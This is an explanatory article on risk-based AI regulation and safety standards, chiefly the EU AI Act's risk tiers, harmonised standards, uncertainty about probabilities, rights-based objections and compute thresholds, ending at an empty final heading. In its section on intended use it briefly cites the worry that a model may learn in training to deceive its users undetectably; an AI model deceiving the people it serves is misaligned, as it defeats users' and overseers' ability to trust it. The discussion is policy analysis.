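# Risk-based AI safety regulation and compliance with safety standards as a basis for government policy

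## What do "risk-based regulation" and "safety standard" mean?

Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties on things that pose more risk, or puts more effort into enforcing the rules on them. A safety standard is a written, agreed specification of what a product or an organisation must do or achieve to count as safe. Governments often use the two together. A legislature decides which activities need strict treatment and sets broad goals for them, and a technical committee outside the legislature works out the detailed requirements for meeting those goals. European product law worked this way for decades before anyone applied the method to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the same pattern. The European Commission calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere.

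### Hazard and risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, risk under the AI Act depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended much else in the Act, did not change this definition.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. The risk it poses depends on how likely and how severe that harm is. Van der Heijden (2019), in *Risk governance and risk-based regulation*, asks whether a huge boulder that may fall off a cliff always poses a risk, or only if it could damage something people value. Under the AI Act's definition, a loose boulder above an empty beach is a hazard that poses almost no risk. If a campsite opens on the beach, the risk rises sharply even though the boulder hasn't changed. The risk from software also depends on how it is used. A program that ranks documents by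 keyword does little harm in a recipe archive but may do a lot when an employer uses it to reject job applications.

The difference matters to any regulator with a limited budget. In The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese imagines an agency that can pursue only one of four options and knows all the relevant numbers exactly. In his example, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which is also the expected harm the agency would prevent by acting.

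| Option | Probability | Size of harm | Risk | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

Option A addresses the biggest hazard, C addresses the biggest risk, and D does the most good for the money. An agency could pick any of these and truthfully call its choice risk-based, because the arithmetic does not determine which principle the agency should follow. For this reason, Coglianese thinks "risk-informed" would be a better name.

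Definitions of risk also vary, and van der Heijden lists ten. The international standards that writers on AI risk draw on define it differently too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could follow ISO 31000 faithfully and still spend most of its effort on threats to its own revenue. The AI Act's definition is much closer to Guide 51's.

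### Four policies with one name

"Risk-based" has an even looser meaning. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) finds no single agreed set of practices behind the label. People use it to describe at least four different policies.

Risk-based regulation often means that the law places more requirements on suppliers of more dangerous products. EU meat safety rules are somewhat like this. Fry explains that when the examination of an animal or carcass indicates a risk to public health, the animal must undergo a further examination.

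Risk-based regulation can also mean requiring firms to manage their own risks. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, uses a "three lines of defence" model. Business managers must identify and control the risks of their work, specialist risk staff review and challenge how they do so, and independent reviewers report each year on whether the firm complied with its risk framework. The regulator examines how the firm handles risk and leaves most individual decisions to the firm.

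Risk-based regulation can also involve limits on acceptable risk. Someone decides how much risk is tolerable, and anything that exceeds that level must be made less risky or stopped. If Coglianese's agency treats an expected loss of more than $20 as unacceptable, it has reason to act on B, C or D but not on A, even though A is the largest hazard. The limit need not be zero. According to Fry, the Australian regulator accepts that some failures in the financial system are inevitable and tries to make them less likely.

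Finally, "risk-based regulation" can refer to how regulators choose where to inspect. Blanc and Faure (2018) describe a risk framework that lets Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, plan its inspections by estimated risk.

None of these policies requires the others. An agency can apply the same rules to every factory and still send its inspectors to the riskiest ones. A law can impose extra duties on a dangerous class of product even if nobody has defined what level of risk is unacceptable.

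### The Hampton Review and the risk-based regulator

The phrase "risk-based regulation" became popular with governments as a name for targeted inspection. Van der Heijden traces it to efforts to make administration cheaper and more efficient under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher in the 1980s, and Fry traces it to complaints in 1990s Britain that over-regulation was holding industry back. In 2004 the British finance minister asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, to review how regulators inspect firms and enforce the law, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008).

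*Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005) reviewed 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than three million inspections a year. Much of that effort was misdirected. Auditors had found waste inspectors visiting a pet cemetery eight times a year. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers made 35,000 inspections of premises they had classed as high-risk, reaching only 60 per cent of them, and over 72,000 inspections of low-risk ones. Only 36 of the 63 national regulators used any kind of risk assessment. Hampton wanted all of them to base their enforcement on it, with "no inspections without a reason". After the Environment Agency began scoring waste sites by risk, its inspections of them fell by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. This is good evidence of a lighter burden on business, but the figures do not cover pollution.

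The government accepted the recommendation and gave British regulators a statutory duty to use risk-based frameworks. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) gives the standard description of how these frameworks work. The regulator starts from risks instead of its rulebook, since no regulator can enforce every rule in every firm all the time. It sets its objectives and decides how much failure it will tolerate. It then assesses the dangers inherent in each firm's business and how well management controls them. It uses this assessment to give the firm a score, which may be simply high, medium or low (the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories), and allocates inspectors and enforcement staff accordingly.

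Black and Baldwin argue that risk-based regulation is not a neutral technical exercise. A number may conceal a hesitant judgement, especially where failures are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable probability, and the level of failure to tolerate is often a political decision. They were writing just after the banking crisis of 2007–9, when the Financial Services Authority, whose framework Hampton had endorsed, was widely thought to have failed the public. They recommended keeping risk-based regulation but combining it with other methods and revising it as firms and markets change. Governments did keep it, and Baldwin and Black (2016) describe it as a key element of the regulatory policy of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and of many of its members.

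### What a standard is, and who writes it

The European Union (2024), in its regulation on standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous application and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) explains that a "standard" is also voluntary under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which calls a specification that firms must follow a "technical regulation".

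A few bodies write most of the standards that matter for AI. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write international standards and issue those on AI jointly, so their titles begin "ISO/IEC". In Europe, standards are written by CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Both operate through national representation, according to a European Parliament summary, so a company or consumer group normally takes part through its own country's delegation. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance that serves much the same purpose as a standard.

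A process standard sets out procedures that an organisation must follow, such as keeping a register of risks. A performance standard sets a result that the organisation must achieve, such as a maximum failure rate, and lets it choose the method. Suppose a firm sells software that sorts job applications. A process standard might require the firm to list the ways the software could go wrong, test for each of them, keep the records and name a responsible manager. A performance standard might require that the software wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants.

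A firm can follow every procedure in a process standard and still sell bad software, because the procedures missed the fault or because staff carried them out without much thought. A performance standard avoids this problem, but only if people can agree on who counts as a qualified applicant and can measure the error rate reliably. For many of the harms that worry AI regulators, people cannot yet agree on comparable definitions or measure errors reliably.

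Risk management standards are process standards. In the usual sequence, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its scope and its criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious it would be, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. A firm that writes its own criteria can therefore complete every step and still be left with a level of risk that outsiders would reject. The first European standard completed for the AI Act, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, is also a process standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records its publication that month.

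### How a voluntary document acquires legal force

A document can come to govern a market even if nobody has to follow it. The EU's system for this dates from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), which the member states' governments adopted. National technical rules were keeping goods from crossing borders. The Community had been responding with a separate, highly technical law for each product, and these laws were multiplying, so the New Approach divided the work differently.

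Under the approach set out in the EU's 1985 resolution, a law contains only the "essential requirements" that a product must meet to be safe. SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe* adds that lawmakers should preferably frame these as performance or functional requirements. They may be general, but under the resolution they should be worded precisely enough to create binding obligations that authorities can enforce even where no standard exists. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write the technical detail. Once they have adopted a standard and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, it becomes a harmonised standard. National authorities must then presume that a product made to that standard satisfies the essential requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

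The standard remains voluntary. A lift manufacturer with an unusual brake may ignore it, but must then prove that the brake meets the essential requirements, while a competitor who followed the standard is initially presumed to meet them. This shift in the burden of proof gives the standard its legal force. Manufacturers can still try new designs, but following the standard is cheaper for nearly all the others.

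The 1985 resolution keeps public authorities responsible for safety, even though committees write the standards. An authority that finds a dangerous product must take it off the market or restrict its sale, even if it is certified. If the standard is at fault, the Commission can have the reference to it withdrawn. The AI Act uses the same arrangement. Its requirements for high-risk systems are the essential requirements, and CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards.

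### AI systems and general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models differently. An AI system is a product with an intended purpose, such as marking exams or filtering spam, and the Act regulates it by the risk of that use. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many systems. The Act regulates these models by their capabilities.

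The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page sums up as "Higher risk, stricter rules". The Act bans practices in the top tier, including social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, including those that sort job applications or score borrowers, may be sold only if they meet strict requirements, most of which apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Chatbots and image generators are subject to disclosure requirements. All other systems, which make up most AI now in use, face no new requirements.

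These tiers are graded rules, but the Act also includes elements of the other policies. Its outright bans set a limit on acceptable risk. The provider of a high-risk system must run its own risk management system for as long as the product is in use, and must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose.

*Risk levels*, from Germany's market regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that general-purpose models stand outside the tiers. Developers cannot list everything that customers will do with such a model, so there is no single use to grade. The Act instead uses the category of "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, with effects that could spread widely through the products built on them. Outside EU law, the most capable models are usually called frontier models, and legislators tend to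 identify them by the amount of computation used in training. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some transparency duties, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The same model may therefore be used in a video game that the Act leaves alone and a hiring tool that it regulates strictly, while the model's developer has the same duties in either case.

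## Why regulate AI according to risk, and what are the objections?

The case for regulating AI by risk is that regulators have limited time and money, and harm is very unevenly distributed. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that complex systems, including AI, tend to produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones. A single rule for all AI systems will be too strict for most and too lenient for the few that matter most. The obvious remedy is to make duties proportionate to risk.

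The European Union also has a legal reason to regulate AI according to risk. The EU treaties bar legislation from going further than its aims require, and *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) treats the risk-based approach as the AI Act's way of meeting that requirement.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose inspecting an AI system costs €50,000 and halves the risk the system poses over the following year. Class A systems each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing €10 million of harm, an expected harm of €10,000. Inspecting one prevents €5,000 of expected harm, a tenth of what the inspection costs. Class B systems each have a 1% chance per year of causing €1 billion of harm, an expected harm of €10 million. Inspecting one prevents €5 million of expected harm, a hundred times the cost of the inspection.

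If there are 990 class A systems and ten class B systems on the market, inspecting all of them costs €50 million and saves just under €55 million, so the uniform rule pays for itself. But €50 million of that saving comes from the ten class B inspections, which cost a total of €500,000. The other 990 inspections cost €49.5 million and save about €5 million. If the regulator can afford only 100 inspections and picks systems at random, it will on average inspect only one of the ten class B systems.

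These calculations assume that the regulator knows the probabilities, can express every harm in euros, and can tell a class A system from a class B system. Critics of risk-based regulation dispute all three assumptions.

### Uniform rules, licences and lawsuits

Uniform rules have advantages that these calculations omit. Nobody has to classify products by risk, and no firm can escape a duty by describing its product as harmless. Such rules work well when the duty is cheap, but badly when it costs €50,000 each time.

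Under a licensing regime, nobody may sell a product until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. Kaminski notes that the United States does this for medicines and nuclear reactors, despite its reputation for disliking precaution, and the legal scholar Andrew Tutt has proposed an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. Licensing makes the maker produce the evidence and lets the regulator see it before anyone gets hurt, which is attractive for class B. If every spam filter needed a licence too, reviewers would spend 99% of their time on class A while class B applications waited in the same queue. A government can avoid this by licensing only the most dangerous systems, which makes licensing a tool of risk-based regulation. Kaminski lists conditional licensing among the tools that AI legislators have neglected.

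Liability works in the opposite order. Firms can sell what they like, and the people they harm can sue. No official has to predict anything, victims receive compensation, and courts and firms learn from each case what goes wrong. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls this approach indisputable in principle but problematic in practice, because AI is so complex and pervasive. Kaminski describes the difficulties in more detail. A claimant may be unable to show which part of an opaque system caused the injury, or that its programmers could have foreseen it. Expert witnesses are expensive. Some harms stay hidden for years, and others are spread so thinly across so many people that no individual has reason to sue. For class B, another problem is that most firms could not pay €1 billion.

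Kaminski accepts these arguments for acting before harm occurs, and has made some of them herself. She objects that legislators may adopt risk regulation and do nothing more. Risk regulation usually doesn't compensate the people it fails to protect, and without lawsuits regulators lose a source of information about their mistakes. She is right, but her objection is a reason to keep liability alongside inspections. An inspection that halves the risk of a class B system still leaves €5 million of expected harm a year.

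### When nobody knows the probability

The 1% figure for class B was invented. For the harms that worry people most, such as a terrorist using AI to create a biological weapon, there is no record of past cases from which to calculate one. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, whose likelihood and impact nobody can calculate, and that "risk" is the wrong word for them. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, distinguish uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they cannot even list the outcomes.

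Suppose, then, that the true probability for class B could lie anywhere from 0.001% to 10% a year.

| Yearly probability | Expected harm | Saving from inspection | Saving minus the €50,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | €10,000 | €5,000 | −€45,000 |
| 0.01% | €100,000 | €50,000 | €0 |
| 0.1% | €1 million | €500,000 | €450,000 |
| 1% | €10 million | €5 million | €4.95 million |
| 10% | €100 million | €50 million | €49.95 million |

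The saving varies by a factor of 10,000, and at the low end inspection costs more than it saves. A regulator could therefore pick the first row to justify leaving class B alone, or the last to justify expanding the inspectorate.

More data would be of limited help. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that statisticians disagree about how to treat an event that has never happened. If 300 class B systems all run for a year without a disaster, analysts can draw different conclusions from that same record. One who divides disasters by system-years gets a probability of zero, which makes inspection worthless. A Bayesian analyst, who updates a prior belief using the data, gets about 0.33% if that prior treats every probability as equally likely, so an inspection saves about €1.7 million. A cautious analyst may instead take the highest probability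 that the record does not rule out with 95% confidence, which is about 1%, and the saving returns to €5 million. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below 0.01%, the break-even point, the regulator would need roughly 30,000 system-years without a disaster.

Gasiola and colleagues warn that if no recorded harm counts as no risk, a firm can lower its assessed risk by keeping fewer records. They call this "risk hacking", and the AI Act makes it possible because providers carry out many of the assessments themselves. As a partial remedy, they suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that a firm reporting zero risk under one would also have to report any higher estimates under the others.

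Like Black and Baldwin, Kaminski warns that a risk figure can hide a political choice, and she worries in particular that voters then cannot hold anyone to account for it. She calls this a "science charade", a phrase she takes from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. In an older example she gives, American regulators chose a conversion factor of one hundred, largely by intuition, to apply animal studies of carcinogens to people. But refusing to give a number can be worse. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who criticised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for leaving terrorist attacks out of its analysis. The Commission's ground was that nobody could quantify them, but leaving them out in effect treated their probability as zero.

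But a regulator can sometimes decide what to do without knowing the probability. If we give the five rows equal weight, the average saving is about €11 million, because the bottom row outweighs all the others. The equal weights are arbitrary, but skipping a €50,000 inspection would make sense only if the regulator were very confident in the top row. By contrast, if banning a class B system would remove all of its risk but cost society €20 million a year in lost benefits, the ban would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 2%, which is well inside the disputed range. So not knowing the probability is a much weaker objection to inspection, testing and reporting than to prohibition.

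The precautionary principle gives this reasoning a legal form. It allows governments to act against serious harm before science has settled how likely the harm is. Vargas and De Gregorio set out the conditions that the European Commission adopted in 2000. Officials must first carry out as full a scientific evaluation as they can and find reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures must be proportionate, consistent with those in similar cases, and open to revision as evidence arrives, and must take account of the costs of acting and of not acting. Officials may also place the burden of proof on the maker. The principle is compatible with regulating by risk, and implies that regulators should favour caution when they have only the table to rely on.

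EU digital law applies the precautionary principle only in part. Vargas and De Gregorio find elements of it in the AI Act's bans and in its technical threshold for models with systemic risk, but no formal reliance on it. They also identify a practical weakness, which is that regulators of digital products mostly depend on companies' self-assessments, whereas European food and medicines agencies can demand a company's data and refuse approval. This dependence makes precaution hard to practise, because only the companies know how risky their products are.

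Ebers defines risk-based regulation more strictly, as applying only to harms whose probability someone can state. He thinks nobody can quantify systemic risks in that way, and concludes that the duties on the most capable models have nothing in common with risk-based regulation in this sense. He may be right about the definition, but that does not make the duties a mistake, because a law confined to measurable risks would cover the failures people have already seen and leave out ones that might be far worse.

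### Small harms that add up

Another objection is that the regulator may leave harmful systems alone. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the accumulated effect may be serious. Whether such a system counts as risky can depend on whether the assessor considers each post separately or all of them together.

A chatbot with a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone in any given conversation will cause about 365 harms a year if it has a million conversations a day. If each harm costs €30,000, the total is about €11 million a year, which puts the chatbot in class B. The risk looks negligible when measured per conversation, so harm should be counted over a year and across all users. The AI Act's definition of risk does not say which period or population to use, so a provider could argue for counting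 it per conversation.

Harm can also accumulate across many separate products. Ten thousand class A systems cause €100 million of expected harm a year, as much as ten class B systems. Inspecting every class A system would still be a poor use of money, costing €500 million to prevent €50 million of harm. A duty that costs each firm €1,000 and removes a fifth of the risk would prevent €20 million of harm for €10 million. This is a good argument for giving the bottom tier light general duties rather than none. If most of the harm comes from one model on which all ten thousand products depend, the regulator may do better still by examining that model once.

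These remedies work only if someone notices the harm. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, gives the example of software that guesses people's gender from their faces. It systematically misgenders transgender people, though many people regard it as trivial. A regulator that classifies such a product as low risk may never collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

### Rights that nobody may trade

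Access Now rejected risk-based regulation altogether in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It argued that companies may weigh risks to their own operations but may not weigh other people's fundamental rights against their own interests, and that they have every reason to play the risks down. It proposed a law requiring anyone who wanted to develop or deploy an AI system, in any field, to show first through a human rights impact assessment that the system did not violate rights. Independent experts and regulators would be involved and would check again once the system was in use. The law would ban outright any use incompatible with human rights, which Access Now believes includes biometric mass surveillance.

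The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their data whether or not a particular use is dangerous. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act lost some of its power to protect human rights by moving away from this rights-based model. Ebers favours risk-based regulation but agrees that rights fit badly into it, because in his view an act either violates a fundamental right or does not, and one cannot rank violations on a smooth scale from trivial to grave.

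Kaminski adds that risk analysis measures effects across a population, so a benefit to many people can hide a large harm to a few. Under the earlier hypothetical standard, hiring software may wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants. A program that scores video interviews would pass if it wrongly rejected 100 of 10,000 qualified applicants, an error rate of 1%. But if 200 of the 10,000 had a speech impairment, and 90 of the 100 rejected applicants were among them, the error rate for that group would be 45%. A regulator can require separate error rates for different groups, but only for groups it has thought of, and someone still has to decide how large a gap between groups is tolerable.

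Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts weigh rights all the time. To decide whether a government may limit a right, a court must judge how serious the interference is and whether the purpose justifies it. This requires only ranking better and worse, not setting a monetary value. Courts do sometimes set one. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully sending his personal data abroad. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, dispute the premise that European AI law is fundamentally driven by rights. They think people believe this because they take the law's language at face value.

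The reply refutes the claim that rights can never be weighed, but it does not show that companies should do the weighing. Unlike a court, a provider assessing its own product does not hear both sides or publish its reasons unless the law requires it to. Access Now's objection to letting companies weigh rights therefore seems sound, and the worry about risk hacking is much the same.

Access Now's own evidence also points to a way to reconcile the two approaches. During the negotiations over the GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities said that people's rights should be respected "regardless of the level of the risks", while accepting that the effort a firm must make to comply could vary with risk. On that view, a job applicant has the same right not to be discriminated against whether the employer uses a spreadsheet or a neural network, but the maker of the neural network may have to do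 more testing. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to systems in the AI Act's lowest tier, but firms and officials may wrongly take "minimal risk" to mean that there is nothing to check.

A risk-based law can also ban some uses outright, without weighing their risks against their benefits. Kaminski complains that risk regulation tends to focus on fixing a technology so that people can use it, and seldom on whether they should use it at all. The AI Act's bans partly answer this complaint, because a company cannot make social scoring lawful by adding safeguards or by estimating that harm is unlikely. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the bans as the precautionary principle in practice, but this fits some of them poorly. A precautionary ban is provisional, and should lapse if good evidence shows that the practice is safe. Few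 opponents of social scoring would change their minds if a study found that it did no measurable damage, because they think people have a right not to be treated that way by an authority.

Even the Act's bans involve some balancing. The Act bans software that infers workers' emotions but permits it for medical or safety reasons. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions that include searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Legislators made these trade-offs in public, which answers the objection to letting companies make them, but not the objection that nobody should make them.

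The campaigners moved some way towards the compromise. By August 2021, in its *Submission to the European Commissions Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Access Now called the proposal a workable framework that needed significant changes. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, 115 organisations asked for a more flexible and future-proof approach to risk. They may have been making the best of a decision that others had already taken. Still, requiring an impact assessment for every AI system would impose costs on even low-risk systems, and people will disagree about whether that matters if they disagree about whether cost should count when rights are at stake.

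### Is the AI Act really risk-based?

Ebers attacks from the other side. He thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach and that the AI Act often fails to follow it. (The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, supported his paper, as he discloses. His conclusions would generally lighten the industry's burden, though several of his criticisms overlap with Kaminski's.)

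Ebers first objects that the AI Act addresses harms but neglects benefits. Some opaque neural networks diagnose disease more accurately than simpler programs whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that such a benefit outweighs the risk, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. Gasiola and colleagues reject the general charge, arguing that legislators weighed purposes and costs when they designed the tiers, which is why the bans have exceptions and most systems face no new duties. Ebers concedes that the Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, but he wants benefits to be a separate test. The two sides are partly discussing different decisions, because even after legislators weigh benefits for a whole category, a hospital still does not know whether one unusually accurate but opaque device is acceptable.

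His second objection is that the categories rest on little evidence. When it proposed the Act, the Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and during the negotiations the Parliament and the member states added categories with little or no explanation. Gasiola and colleagues, who defend the Act's logic, also find that the Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating risk. Scarce evidence is normal for a new technology, and it is a reason to make the list easy to revise and to publish the grounds for each entry, rather than to do nothing.

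Third, Ebers objects that the Act classifies systems by a list of uses without examining each system individually. A tool that finds duplicate records or polishes prose can be classified as high-risk because of the sector that uses it. Its provider can claim an exemption but must document why the tool qualifies.

However, classifying systems case by case is itself expensive. If assessing each of the 1,000 systems in the earlier example well enough to classify it costs €10,000, assessing them all costs €10 million before a single inspection. A crude list that catches all ten class B systems and wrongly includes 50 from class A wastes only €2.25 million on needless inspections. But each class B system that the list missed would cost society €4.95 million, as much as 110 needless inspections of class A. This favours a broad list that exempts harmless products, roughly as the Act does, provided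 firms do not abuse the exemption.

A list should at least make classification predictable, but so far this one has not. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) reports that the appliedAI Institute for Europe examined more than 100 AI systems and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%. A firm with a system in that last group still bears some of the cost of case-by-case assessment, because it has to pay someone to work out which category applies.

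Kaminski and Ebers both object to the sharp boundaries between tiers. Two products may pose almost the same risk, yet one has to meet the full set of requirements and the other almost none. Ebers gives the example of software that advises patients but falls just outside the legal definition of a medical device. The Act does allow some gradation within the high-risk tier; human oversight, for instance, must match the system's risks and autonomy. But the jump in requirements between tiers gives every firm near a boundary a reason to seek the tier where compliance costs less.

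## How do laws decide which AI is risky enough to regulate?

Legislators can't directly observe the risk of an AI product before people use it, so they sort products by something easier to observe that usually accompanies risk. The AI Act sorts AI systems by their intended use. For general-purpose models, the Act and several American state laws start from the amount of computation used in training, and the state laws also use the developer's revenue. Some critics would rather test what a model can do, or regulate the company instead of the model. All of these measures will sometimes cover a safe product or miss a dangerous one.

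### Intended use

An AI system can become high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act in two ways. The first applies to products whose safety EU law already regulates. Annex I lists the relevant laws, and Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives those on lifts, toys and vehicles as examples. AI is high-risk on this ground if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale. If manufacturers may assess the product themselves, its AI is not high-risk on this ground.

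The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the AI Act's definition of "safety component". According to its recitals, the old definition risked classing more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. Under the new wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that serves only convenience, performance or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that saves time by sending lifts to the busiest floors would not normally count, but it would if a fault in it could open the doors onto an empty shaft.

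The other way is through Annex III, a list of uses that includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. A system on this list escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. To claim this exemption, the provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
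- prepares material for a later assessment

ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives document classification as an example of a task that can be exempt from high-risk classification. But a system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating their characteristics or behaviour, cannot use the exemption. A program that files job applications by date could therefore qualify, while one that predicts which applicants will work hard could not. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must still register it.

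A use-based law without a workable exemption can cover far too much. Texas legislators considered HB 1709 until March 2025, a bill covering any AI decision that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or certain other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

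A use-based law can also miss dangerous systems, because the provider says what its system is for. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company might therefore try to avoid the high-risk category by writing "not for hiring" in its terms of service while advertising to recruiters. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would not allow this. The guidelines, which do not bind the courts, would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

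If a chatbot's provider clearly and consistently excludes hiring as a use, but an employer adapts the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer takes on the provider's legal duties because it has changed the intended purpose. This closes the loophole on paper, but it gives the duties to a company that may know very little about how the model works.

The list is also incomplete. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. Covering a dangerous use in a new area would require new legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, it may deceive its own users, who can do little to detect this.

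### Counting operations

Training compute does not depend on what the provider says about its product. It is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model, and a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

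The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the higher figure first appeared in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Four hypothetical models show how these thresholds work.

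| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above EU line? | Above US line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Very large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Very large but sparse | 50 billion out of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Small | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

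A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it can be very large and still fall below both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group, used parameter count and dataset size to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By the formula, a model with 405 billion parameters would use that much compute on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that training compute is appealing as a measure because it correlates strongly with capability among models of a given type and is fairly easy to define and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold also automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can see which companies are gathering the resources for a huge training run and can roughly predict how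 capable the resulting model will be. They can therefore prepare before the model exists, which they could not do if they relied on testing finished models.

A model's training compute is easy to verify only with access to the developer's records. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. A model estimated at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore plausibly have used 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold.

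Even the developer may not be sure which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They report that post-training, which refines a model after its main training, takes perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the total. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on main training and post-training makes up 15 per cent of the total, the model crosses the EU threshold only if post-training counts. Legislators can decide what counts, but states may decide differently, and a developer near the threshold has good reason to argue for the smaller total.

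### How many models cross the lines?

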